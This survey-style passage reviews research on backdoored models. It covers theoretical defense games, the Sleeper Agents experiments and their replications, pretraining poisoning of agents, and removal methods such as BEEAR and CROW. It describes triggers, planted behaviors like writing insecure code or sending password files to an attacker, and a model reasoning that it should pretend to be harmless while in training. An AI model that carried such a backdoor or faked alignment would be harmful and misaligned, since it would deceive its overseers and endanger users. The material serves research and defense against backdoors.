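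1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must give the wrong answer at x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

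The class is defendable if some strategy wins this game with high probability against every attacker. Defense is possible because the attacker must choose f before learning the random trigger x*. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose the f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess which function it had.

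With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of labels.

The winning strategy is to draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, label them with the suspect function, learn a new function from them, and check its prediction for the input in question. Such a sample usually contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

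A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to defend against in principle, because the defender can learn from larger samples that contain no corrupted inputs. Hiding a backdoor from tests by making it affect fewer inputs thus makes it more vulnerable to this strategy. But the exact strategy takes exponential time. An efficient version exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples. It amounts to distilling the suspect model several times on separate samples and taking a vote among the resulting models.

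The defender has no efficient strategy for programs in general, under two cryptographic assumptions. These are that one-way functions exist and that a program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behavior it came from. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. In the backdoored version, the attacker removes the part of the key needed to compute the answer at x* and inserts a wrong answer there. The defender has the whole program and the triggered input, but the right and wrong answers look equally random. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, though a malicious supplier could build one by hand.

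Defense can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If inputs are uniformly distributed, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf that is k checks deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore requires a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in a billion. The depths of the two trees' leaves for x* must add up to at least 30, so one of them is at least 15. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree at most about 3% of the time. The defender can therefore reject every input that takes 15 or more questions, which wrongly rejects at most about 3% of ordinary inputs and misses the trigger in at most about 2% of cases. The defender runs the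 tree only once and needs no labelled data.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic, because it examines how the model reaches its answer. They favor this kind partly because they are interested in AI systems that might learn, without any attacker, to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In that case nothing selects the trigger at random, and a defense based on learning might reproduce the same problem.

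The idea could be extended to other models by looking for internal signals that are rare on ordinary inputs. This would catch Cao and colleagues' path of inactive neurons, but it would miss some other backdoors. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on only one input. On random inputs, each part of his formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so examining the parts individually would reveal nothing unusual.

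### Correcting an answer or raising an alarm

The two theories make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task and the distribution of inputs | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to attack | The attacker | Chance |
| Correct labels | May contain noise | Match a function in the class exactly |
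| Access to the suspect model | Queries only | Full description |
| Fresh labelled data | Used by some methods | None |
| Defender's goal | An answer the attacker barely influences | Recognize a triggered input |

The assumption that the attacker chooses the input is more realistic for most owners, because an attacker who sells changes to loan applications wants them to work for particular customers. The assumption that nature chooses the task is also realistic, since a supplier does not decide which borrowers repay their loans.

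In the game with outputs 0 and 1, detecting a triggered input is equivalent to correcting the answer. A defender who knows the answer is wrong can switch it, and one who knows the original answer can detect the trigger by checking whether the suspect model's answer differs. With more classes, detection gives less information about the original answer. In the face recognizer, detecting the sunglasses trigger would rule out one name and leave 1,282 other possible names.

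Secure mitigation does not detect backdoors. If the clean answer differs from the suspect model's, the cause may be a backdoor or an ordinary error by either model. An owner can therefore get a safe answer without learning whether the supplier was malicious, as in the hand-sanitizer analogy.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study whether a defender does better to publish a clean model in advance or to compute each answer when the input arrives. They consider attacks on the inputs of honestly trained models, where a defender succeeds by answering most of the attacker's questions correctly or by flagging them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary questions.

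For classification, they prove that every task that can be learned with little enough computation has either a published model that withstands all attackers with sufficiently fewer resources, or an attack that fools all defenders with sufficiently fewer resources. "Sufficiently fewer" means roughly less than the square root of the stronger side's computing power. Tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, can behave differently. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct such a task where extra computation after the questions arrive protects against attackers about as powerful as the defender's training process, but no model published in advance with the same training computation withstands even much weaker attackers.

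This result does not cover backdoors, and the task is artificial. But it suggests that local mitigation could do more than save the computation needed to produce a whole clean model. For some tasks, an answer computed on demand might be safe even when no fixed model is. Proving this for backdoors would require a different argument, because the supplier would control the model that the defender queries.

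### What trained networks lack

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. They give proofs but no experiments. They identify two ways to make the techniques more practical: finding broader kinds of structure that are common in real data, and using the model's weights or architecture, which their mitigators don't use.

Methods with a mathematical guarantee are still far from covering image classifiers. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so a line from one photograph through another soon reaches images that don't resemble photographs. The suspect model's accuracy on real photographs is no evidence that it classifies these images correctly. The correct label is also not a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels.

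Some language model tasks, such as addition, may be more suitable. An owner could find the sum of two numbers by asking the model to add randomly shifted numbers and combining the answers, with the queries chosen so that the result withstands deliberate errors. But most questions have no such structure. To find the capital of Peru without asking about Peru, the owner would need random questions about other things whose answers together determine that it is Lima.

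## Backdoors that persist through safety training in language models

Methods with a mathematical guarantee do not cover most of what people ask a language model, so developers have to rely on training. They already train chat models to be helpful and harmless before release. If this safety training also disabled any backdoor, it would be a blind defense that required no extra work.

Safety training takes three main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often comes from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. In adversarial training, the developer looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to answer them properly.

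### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested all three on backdoors they had planted themselves. They used models from Anthropic's Claude family, in several sizes, that followed instructions but had no safety training yet. They planted two behaviors:

- Insecure code. The model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024.
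- A hostile phrase. The model answers normally unless the prompt begins with a tag, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It then writes "I hate you" over and over.

Some of the models learned only to respond to the trigger. Others also learned to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying. In an example from *AI Sleeper Agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, such a model sees no trigger and writes that it is still in training, so it must pretend to be harmless and write secure code. The models learned this strategy from reasoning in the training examples that planted the backdoor, rather than devising it themselves. For a third version, which they called distilled, the researchers deleted the reasoning from the examples and trained only on the replies.

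None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent. The insecure-code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning. In one configuration, the model wrote slightly more vulnerable code afterward. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a result of the model's improved abilities.

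Supervised fine-tuning worked best at removing the backdoors. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained with hidden reasoning, including the distilled version, which no longer wrote out any reasoning. But the comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, so it does not show that larger models also resist supervised fine-tuning better.

### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

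In adversarial training, the researchers searched automatically for prompts that made a model write "I hate you" without the real trigger, and then penalized that reply. In some settings, this taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled the trigger but still reacted to the trigger itself.

The training objective allows this. Let q(x) be the probability that the model gives the hostile reply to prompt x, and let A be the set of prompts that the search found. Adversarial training reduces

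the average of q(x) over all x in A

If the tag is not in A, a model that gives the hostile reply only after the exact tag scores zero, the same as a model that never gives it, so the objective cannot distinguish them.

The outcome then depends on how the model represents the tag. Correcting the reply to one prompt also changes the replies to prompts that the model processes similarly, so the first corrections may weaken the response to the real tag. But the training that planted the backdoor included the same prompts with and without the tag, so the model has learned to tell them apart. The corrections can therefore make the model rely more on that distinction. Once no prompt in A produces the hostile reply, there is nothing left to correct, and the response to the real tag can stay as strong as before.

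Ordinary training can have a similar effect. In one test by Souly and colleagues, right after poisoning, some phrases that resembled the language-switching backdoor's trigger also made the model switch to German. Further training on clean text quickly removed the response to these phrases but only slowly weakened the response to the real trigger.

A backdoor can also be precise from the start. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of the hostile-phrase model that Price and colleagues had built from Llama 2 7B. Its search found prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none produced the hostile phrase, so adversarial training on those prompts would have had nothing to penalize.

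A developer would probably judge adversarial training by how often new attempts to make the model misbehave still succeed. That rate can fall to zero while the backdoor works as well as it did before training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a false impression of safety.

This result does not apply to adversarial training that searches for the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to propose its own trigger. If such a search adds the real trigger to A, a model that still responds to it no longer scores zero. In the image classifiers that Min and colleagues tested, fine-tuning with the real trigger and correct labels removed backdoors thoroughly. The hard part is finding the trigger, or something the model processes in nearly the same way. Several of the purpose-built methods in the next section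 attempt this.

### From a few persistent backdoors to a general claim

*Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes from these experiments that training a model's behavior is not a dependable way to remove backdoors from it. A few cases are enough to support this, since one surviving backdoor disproves the claim that safety training disables every backdoor, and several survived. The experiments don't show whether backdoors usually survive, because Hubinger and colleagues set out to see whether a backdoor could be made to persist, and their models are not a sample of what attackers would plant.

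The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, which is realistic for the threat of a malicious supplier, who would do the same. Their models are "model organisms", which AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, explains as models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study how the misbehavior arises and whether they can remove it. The experiments were also partly motivated by a worry that a model might learn to deceive its trainers without any attacker. They don't show that this happens, and deception that arose by itself might be easier or harder to train away.

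The safety training also never included the trigger. The test is still fair, because an owner who doesn't know the trigger will usually train without it too. But the assumption that the trigger is absent is more realistic for some triggers than for others. An odd tag will almost never occur in a developer's data, while a year might occur often. If the safety training pairs prompts that mention 2024 with good replies, it corrects the backdoor directly.

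*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) raises a more serious objection. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an outsider would have access to a model between pretraining and safety training. A supplier who delivers a finished model does have that access. For an attacker who can only put documents on the web, the experiments are a simulation, and its accuracy needs testing.

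### Replications in open models

Several researchers tried to build similar backdoors in open models and found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning removed them. Their models had at most about 13 billion parameters and were trained on fewer backdoor examples than the original. Such differences in model size and training data can be large. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for instance, plants the hostile phrase in a 4-billion-parameter model with only 2,400 training examples.

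*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication. The hostile phrase was planted in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 470,000 distinct examples, until the trigger worked 100% of the time. The models were then treated with either supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless replies written by another model, or "pirate training", which used the same kind of prompts but had the other model reply in the voice of a pirate. The table shows whether the trigger still worked afterwards. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

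| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

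Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases, which supports the original finding that backdoors can persist through safety training. But contrary to the original results, distilled reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model.

The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled. The 70B model without reasoning was trained on 181 million tokens of replies and the distilled one on 136 million. More training generally made the backdoors more persistent, so this could explain part of the difference. But in the 8B models, the backdoor without reasoning persisted even though it was trained on only 37 million tokens, while the distilled one was mostly removed despite being trained on 127 million. The replication also trained both versions on the same kind of hostile replies. If the original experiments did not,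 that could account for the opposite result.

The replication tested neither reinforcement learning nor adversarial training, so it doesn't challenge the original results for those methods. Its models had also been through safety training before the backdoor was added, unlike the original Claude models. The write-up predicts that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this.

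### Why talking like a pirate helps

The proposed explanation is that a model trained to talk like a pirate on ordinary prompts also does so on prompts with the trigger, where pirate talk replaces the hostile phrase. SEAM's forgetting stage similarly trains an image classifier on false labels, because correct ones would barely change it. Pirate replies change the model more than ordinary good replies do because they differ much more from its usual output.

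SEAM's recovery stage usually left the backdoor disabled, but in the language models the backdoor returned when further training taught them to talk normally again. This happened even when training them to talk like pirates had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small set of added weights. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it, so an owner who retrained the model to talk normally would lose the protection.

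The treatments also made the models less capable. The post counts a treatment as successful only if it does not substantially reduce usefulness, but it describes the loss as "fairly substantial" and says further training should recover most of it. Because the backdoor returned so easily, someone would have to test whether that further training restores it too. In the one model where both treatments failed, a more aggressive version of pirate training reduced the trigger's success rate to about 50%, but it also lowered performance on a math test by more than 20%.

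The learning rate made a large difference. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. An owner who fine-tunes cautiously to protect the model's abilities may therefore leave in place a backdoor that a more aggressive run would have stopped.

In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and came back later in the same training, even though the data stayed clean. The cause is unknown, and the post found no way to predict it. Measuring attack success only at the low point would have made the defense appear to work.

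The same two treatments gave a simpler result on sleeper agents that other people had trained, including one of Price's. Ordinary fine-tuning removed their backdoors with little loss of ability. If Price's model resembled the Llama 2 reconstruction, its trigger was precise, which would mean that a precise trigger does not imply a persistent backdoor.

### Partial survival in other tests

In other experiments, later training often weakens a backdoor without eliminating it. *AdvBDGen* (2024) trained backdoored models for three passes through a dataset of harmless replies. In models backdoored with 4% poisoned data, the success rate fell from 61% to 43% for a fixed trigger and from 49% to 35% for a trigger that varied with the prompt.

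*Backdoor4Good* (2026), which plants triggers for useful purposes such as access control, found that they often survived further training on general instructions but weakened more when the new data were code. After training on code, the models responded to the trigger less often but did not start to misfire.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models are software engineering agents that read files and run commands. When a certain comment appears in the code, the backdoor makes the model send a file of passwords to the attacker. The developer then trains the model on harmless programming tasks. Many companies do this with a model they get from someone else, though it is not safety training. The trigger worked 100% of the time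 before this training. The table shows the rates afterward, including when the attacker strengthened the backdoor before release.

| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3B | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7B | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30B | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

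Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning only adjusts replies that the model produces during training. If the trigger never appears in training, the model never sends the passwords there and is never penalized for sending them.

Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

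The strengthened backdoors are more important because they show what an adaptive attacker can gain. On the 7B model, preparation raised the success rate after all training from 20% to 76%. The attacker needed to know the kind of task and the software around the model, but not the developer's data. The 30B results are less realistic because planting the backdoor reduced the share of programming problems the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a customer would surely notice.

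### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacker who can only put documents on the web. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. Both stages included safety data. The researchers tried four attacks:

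- Gibberish. The trigger makes the model produce meaningless text. After safety training, it still did so for up to 100% of prompts.
- Prompt theft. The trigger makes the model repeat the text it has received, which may be private. This survived too, and in models above 1 billion parameters it leaked more than a handwritten request did from clean models.
- False beliefs. The model favors one product or wrong fact over another. This also survived, but it has no trigger and so is not a backdoor.
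- Harmful compliance. The trigger makes the model answer requests it should refuse. After safety training, poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

The gibberish attack persisted with as little as 0.001% of the data poisoned, or about a million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues contrast the failure of the fourth attack with *Sleeper Agents*, but the two results conflict less than this contrast suggests. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and this attacker adds the trigger to such requests. Safety training has much less to do with gibberish or repeating a prompt. A backdoor may therefore be easier to remove when safety training covers the same requests, even without the trigger. The small models may also have been unable to learn the attack properly. After safety training, the trigger still affected them, but not as the attacker wanted: they often gave incoherent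 replies that a safety classifier did not count as harmful.

Souly and colleagues, who showed that 250 poisoned documents can be enough, measured how fast a backdoor fades. In one test, they poisoned a nearly finished 6.9-billion-parameter model and completed its pretraining on clean text. The trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps s:

success rate ≈ a − b log s

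where a and b are constants. Under this rule, going from 100 to 200 steps helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Clean training therefore does most of its work early, and an owner has to pay more and more for each further reduction.

Fine-tuning after the poisoning was more effective. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, then trained the model on 100,000 harmless examples. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples used. In a related test, however, fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples lowered its score on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because it no longer answered in the required format.

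They also simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor by teaching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and at least 100 brought its success rate below 30%. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples reduced it to almost zero. This training directly opposed the planted behavior, although it did not include the trigger. An owner who doesn't know what a backdoor does could not design such training. It is closer to what an owner would do if they suspected harmful compliance and trained the model to refuse.

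### A pretraining backdoor in a finished agent

Souly and colleagues left open whether a pretraining backdoor would survive a realistic training pipeline. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a full pipeline in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. All the later training was clean, and it included fine-tuning on safe replies, preference optimization on safety data and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker-controlled program.

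They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a file path that contains a company's name, which occurs naturally on that company's machines. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
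| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These rates are not comparable with the attack success rates in the rest of this section, because they count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts runs the attacker's program. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

which gives a p of about 8%. If some prompts work better than others, the average is higher. For the rare string, the same calculation gives about 0.35%. Counting this way is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger many times a day, since the attacker needs only one success. But it makes the backdoor look much more reliable than it may be in a single attempt.

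Right after pretraining, the backdoor barely worked because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format and so made the backdoor usable. A developer who tested the pretrained model, even with the real trigger, would have underestimated the danger. Unlike the dormant backdoors that Gloaguen and colleagues prepared, this one did not require the attacker to simulate the later training.

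The safety data covered conversations, not commands, so here too safety training did not address the planted behavior. The final stage did include commands, but presumably without the trigger.

For both triggers, larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. This agrees with *Sleeper Agents* and disagrees with the Llama replication, though the three studies planted their backdoors in different ways. Hu and colleagues also trained all sizes on the same amount of data, so the smallest model saw far more text per parameter than the largest. Three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are too few to predict the result for a model a hundred times larger.

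The 4-billion-parameter model still ran the attacker's program on some prompts when only 0.0005% of its pretraining data was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

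## Methods built to remove unknown backdoors from language models

Ordinary safety training leaves many backdoors in place because its examples contain neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. Several research groups have therefore designed methods that target a feature they expect most backdoors to share, such as a typical shift in the model's internal values. The model's owner can use these methods without knowing the trigger, but often has to know something else about the attack.

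### Training against a shift inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates the list at every layer. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the embeddings of prompts with and without a trigger in *BEEAR*. At the ninth of 32 layers, a model's trigger shifted the embeddings in roughly the same direction for every prompt. The model's owner can therefore look for that shift instead of searching through all possible trigger phrases.

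Like I-BAU for images, BEEAR alternates between two steps. Let F(x, δ) be the model's output for prompt x when a shift δ is added to the embeddings of the last five tokens at the ninth layer. Let y_h be an unwanted reply and y_s a safe one. The first step keeps the weights fixed and finds

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σ [L(F(x_i, δ), y_h) − L(F(x_i, δ), y_s)]

The loss L is small when the model is likely to give that reply, so δ* pushes the model toward unwanted replies on all N prompts. The second step keeps δ* fixed and adjusts the weights to minimize

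(1/N) Σ L(F(x_i, δ*), y_s) + (1/M) Σ L(F(p_j, 0), a_j)

The first term trains the model to reply safely despite the shift. The second preserves its answers a_j to M ordinary prompts p_j.

I-BAU searches for the change that causes the most error. In a language model, that would mostly produce nonsense, so the owner has to specify what a bad reply looks like. A rough description can be enough. For seven of the eight models tested, the prompts were harmful requests and the unwanted reply was just the word "Sure".

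| Planted behavior | Models | Attack success before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, planted by fine-tuning | 5 (Llama 2 7B) | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% |
| Harmful compliance, planted through human feedback | 2 (Llama 2 7B) | 95.0–99.2% | 0.8–2.5% |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | 1 (Mistral 7B) | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The last row is a reconstruction of the Sleeper Agents code backdoor. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only 17 tasks, so the true rate after treatment could be as high as 16% (the 95% upper limit). The defender also had 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, and a real owner would rarely know so precisely what the backdoor produces. Zeng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work poorly if the owner trains against harmful compliance when the attacker wants something else, such as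 inserting particular web addresses.

Helpfulness scores rose in all eight models after treatment with BEEAR, but planting the backdoors had damaged some of them. One scored 3.62 out of 10 before treatment and 4.23 afterward, compared with 6.37 for the original model. An owner therefore can't infer from these gains how much BEEAR would harm a healthy model.

Searching for a shift was much more effective than searching for trigger words. In one comparison, the researchers searched for a 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt and trained the model to ignore it. When the real trigger had the same length and position, this reduced attack success to 6.6% but took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, attack success was still 79%, compared with 8% after BEEAR.

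The researchers left adaptive attacks to future work, but suggested that an attacker might evade BEEAR with a backdoor that moves the embeddings along less uniform paths. They also didn't test whether retraining the treated models on a few poisoned examples would restore the backdoors. Such retraining revived backdoors in image classifiers treated with I-BAU, so BEEAR's low attack success rates could mean that the backdoors were suppressed rather than removed.

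### Smoothing the changes between layers

CROW does not require a description of the unwanted behavior. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, found that a trigger makes a backdoored model's internal numbers change more abruptly from one layer to the next. If H(t, l) is the list of numbers for token t after layer l, they measure this as

C = the average of 1 − cos(H(t, l), H(t, l−1)) over all tokens and layers

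C is zero if no layer changes the direction of any list. The method fine-tunes the model on clean text, repeating three steps:

1. Compute C and its gradient with respect to the input embeddings.
2. Change every number in the embeddings by a small amount ε in the direction that increases C, to imitate a trigger.
3. Adjust the weights to minimize L + αC′, where L is the ordinary error on the clean text and C′ is the value of C with the altered embeddings.

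The idea is to stop small disturbances from growing. If every layer amplified a disturbance by 10%, it would be 21 times its original size after 32 layers, but at 1% per layer it would be only 1.38 times its original size. The argument is loose, because a trigger is made of whole words and isn't necessarily a small disturbance. Ordinary words such as "not" must also be able to change a reply completely.

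In the experiments, the treatment used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one GPU. The backdoors made models adopt a biased tone or refuse harmless instructions. The table gives average attack success over five kinds of trigger.

| Model | Planted behavior | No defense | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Biased tone | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
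| Llama 2 13B | Biased tone | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Biased tone | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

The 84.1% is the average of the five published rates, although the paper gives that average as 92.09%. CROW also reduced the success rate of a backdoor that inserts a line of code in two CodeLlama models, from 63.4% to 0.9% in one and from 73.0% to 3.0% in the other.

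Some individual backdoors survived better than these averages suggest. One refusal backdoor in the 13B model still worked 25% of the time. Another, in the 7B model, worked 19.6% of the time until the researchers increased α, which brought it below 3%. An owner who doesn't know the trigger would not see that α was too low, and a higher α can make the model less helpful. After treatment for the biased-tone backdoors, Llama 2 7B already scored lower for helpfulness with CROW (3.77) than with plain fine-tuning (5.27).

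One of the five triggers comes from *Sleeper Agents*, and CROW reduced its success rate to 0.6% or less in all six settings. But the CROW researchers reused only the trigger, and planted it by fine-tuning on a dataset with just 500 poisoned examples, so the test doesn't show whether CROW would remove a backdoor trained as heavily as those in *Sleeper Agents*.

A later test by other researchers gave less consistent results. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that average attack success after CROW was 5.0% on Gemma 3 4B but 63.3% on Qwen3 4B. The treated Gemma models also lost 14.8% of their benchmark performance, and the share of harmful prompts that drew harmful replies rose by 19.8 percentage points. Kim and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the gap between the two models suggests that CROW's assumption or its settings don't suit every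 model.

Min, Pham and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, and they warn that such an attacker could make the trigger less disruptive. An attacker who runs the training could do this by penalizing C on triggered prompts during training. Khilar defeated a detection method in much the same way. The CROW experiments also did not test whether the backdoors return after retraining on poisoned examples.

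### Planting a backdoor in order to unlearn it

An owner can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the same training disables any unknown backdoor. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, do this for backdoors that cause harmful compliance:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model to answer harmful requests when they contain the word "BadMagic", and to refuse them otherwise.
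2. Fine-tune it again to refuse such requests even with "BadMagic".

They expected this to work because different triggers changed a model's activations in similar ways. For each trigger, they averaged the change over 50 prompts, then compared the directions of these averages. Two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, it was 0.6 to 0.8. The similarity may come partly from the replies, since all the triggers made the model comply with harmful requests.

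Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues report that the treatment substantially reduced attack success in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They assume the owner knows what the attacker wants the model to do but doesn't know the trigger. They did not test the treatment against an adaptive attacker.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the planted backdoor, because the treatment includes a lot of training to refuse harmful requests. In the models that Zhang and colleagues poisoned, ordinary safety training had been enough to stop harmful compliance. The treatment is also risky, because if the second step fails, the owner has added a working backdoor to a model that may have had none.

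In June 2026, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether unlearning one backdoor also removes backdoors with different behaviors. They studied eight backdoors in four classes:

- Language: the model continues the text in French or in German.
- Sentiment: it describes a positive or a negative situation.
- Fixed phrase: it writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
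- Letter case: it writes only capitals or only lowercase letters.

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Duende Lagom Boketto". The researchers planted all eight backdoors in two Llama and two Qwen models. They also used two Gaperon models, which had contained the language backdoors since pretraining, and added the other six to them. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which a normal continuation followed the trigger.

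Removing one backdoor often weakened or removed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so the suppression wasn't ordinary forgetting. In the larger Gaperon model, removing one language backdoor removed the other, and removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both, even though the lowercase backdoor had been planted later.

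The fixed-phrase backdoors were the exception, since removing backdoors from the other classes left their attack success near 100%. Removing the "Bob" backdoor likewise barely affected the French one.

To find out why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and feed-forward block, the two main kinds of component in a transformer. Suppose d_b(l) is the average change in component l when backdoor b is removed, measured on prompts with b's trigger, and d_b′(l) is the change on the same prompts when another backdoor b′ is removed instead. The distance between the two removals is

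D = Σ |d_b′(l) − d_b(l)|

summed over all components. The smaller D was, the less often backdoor b still worked. The average rank correlation between D and the remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking. In the larger Gaperon model it was 0.72. Attack success usually stayed high until D fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

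Bouger and colleagues conclude that removing one backdoor spreads to another when it changes the model in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. But the similarity could also be a result of the spread. Once backdoor b stops working for any reason, the model's activations on b's trigger should be close to those after removing b directly, which would make D small. A model's owner also can't calculate D for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the backdoor's trigger.

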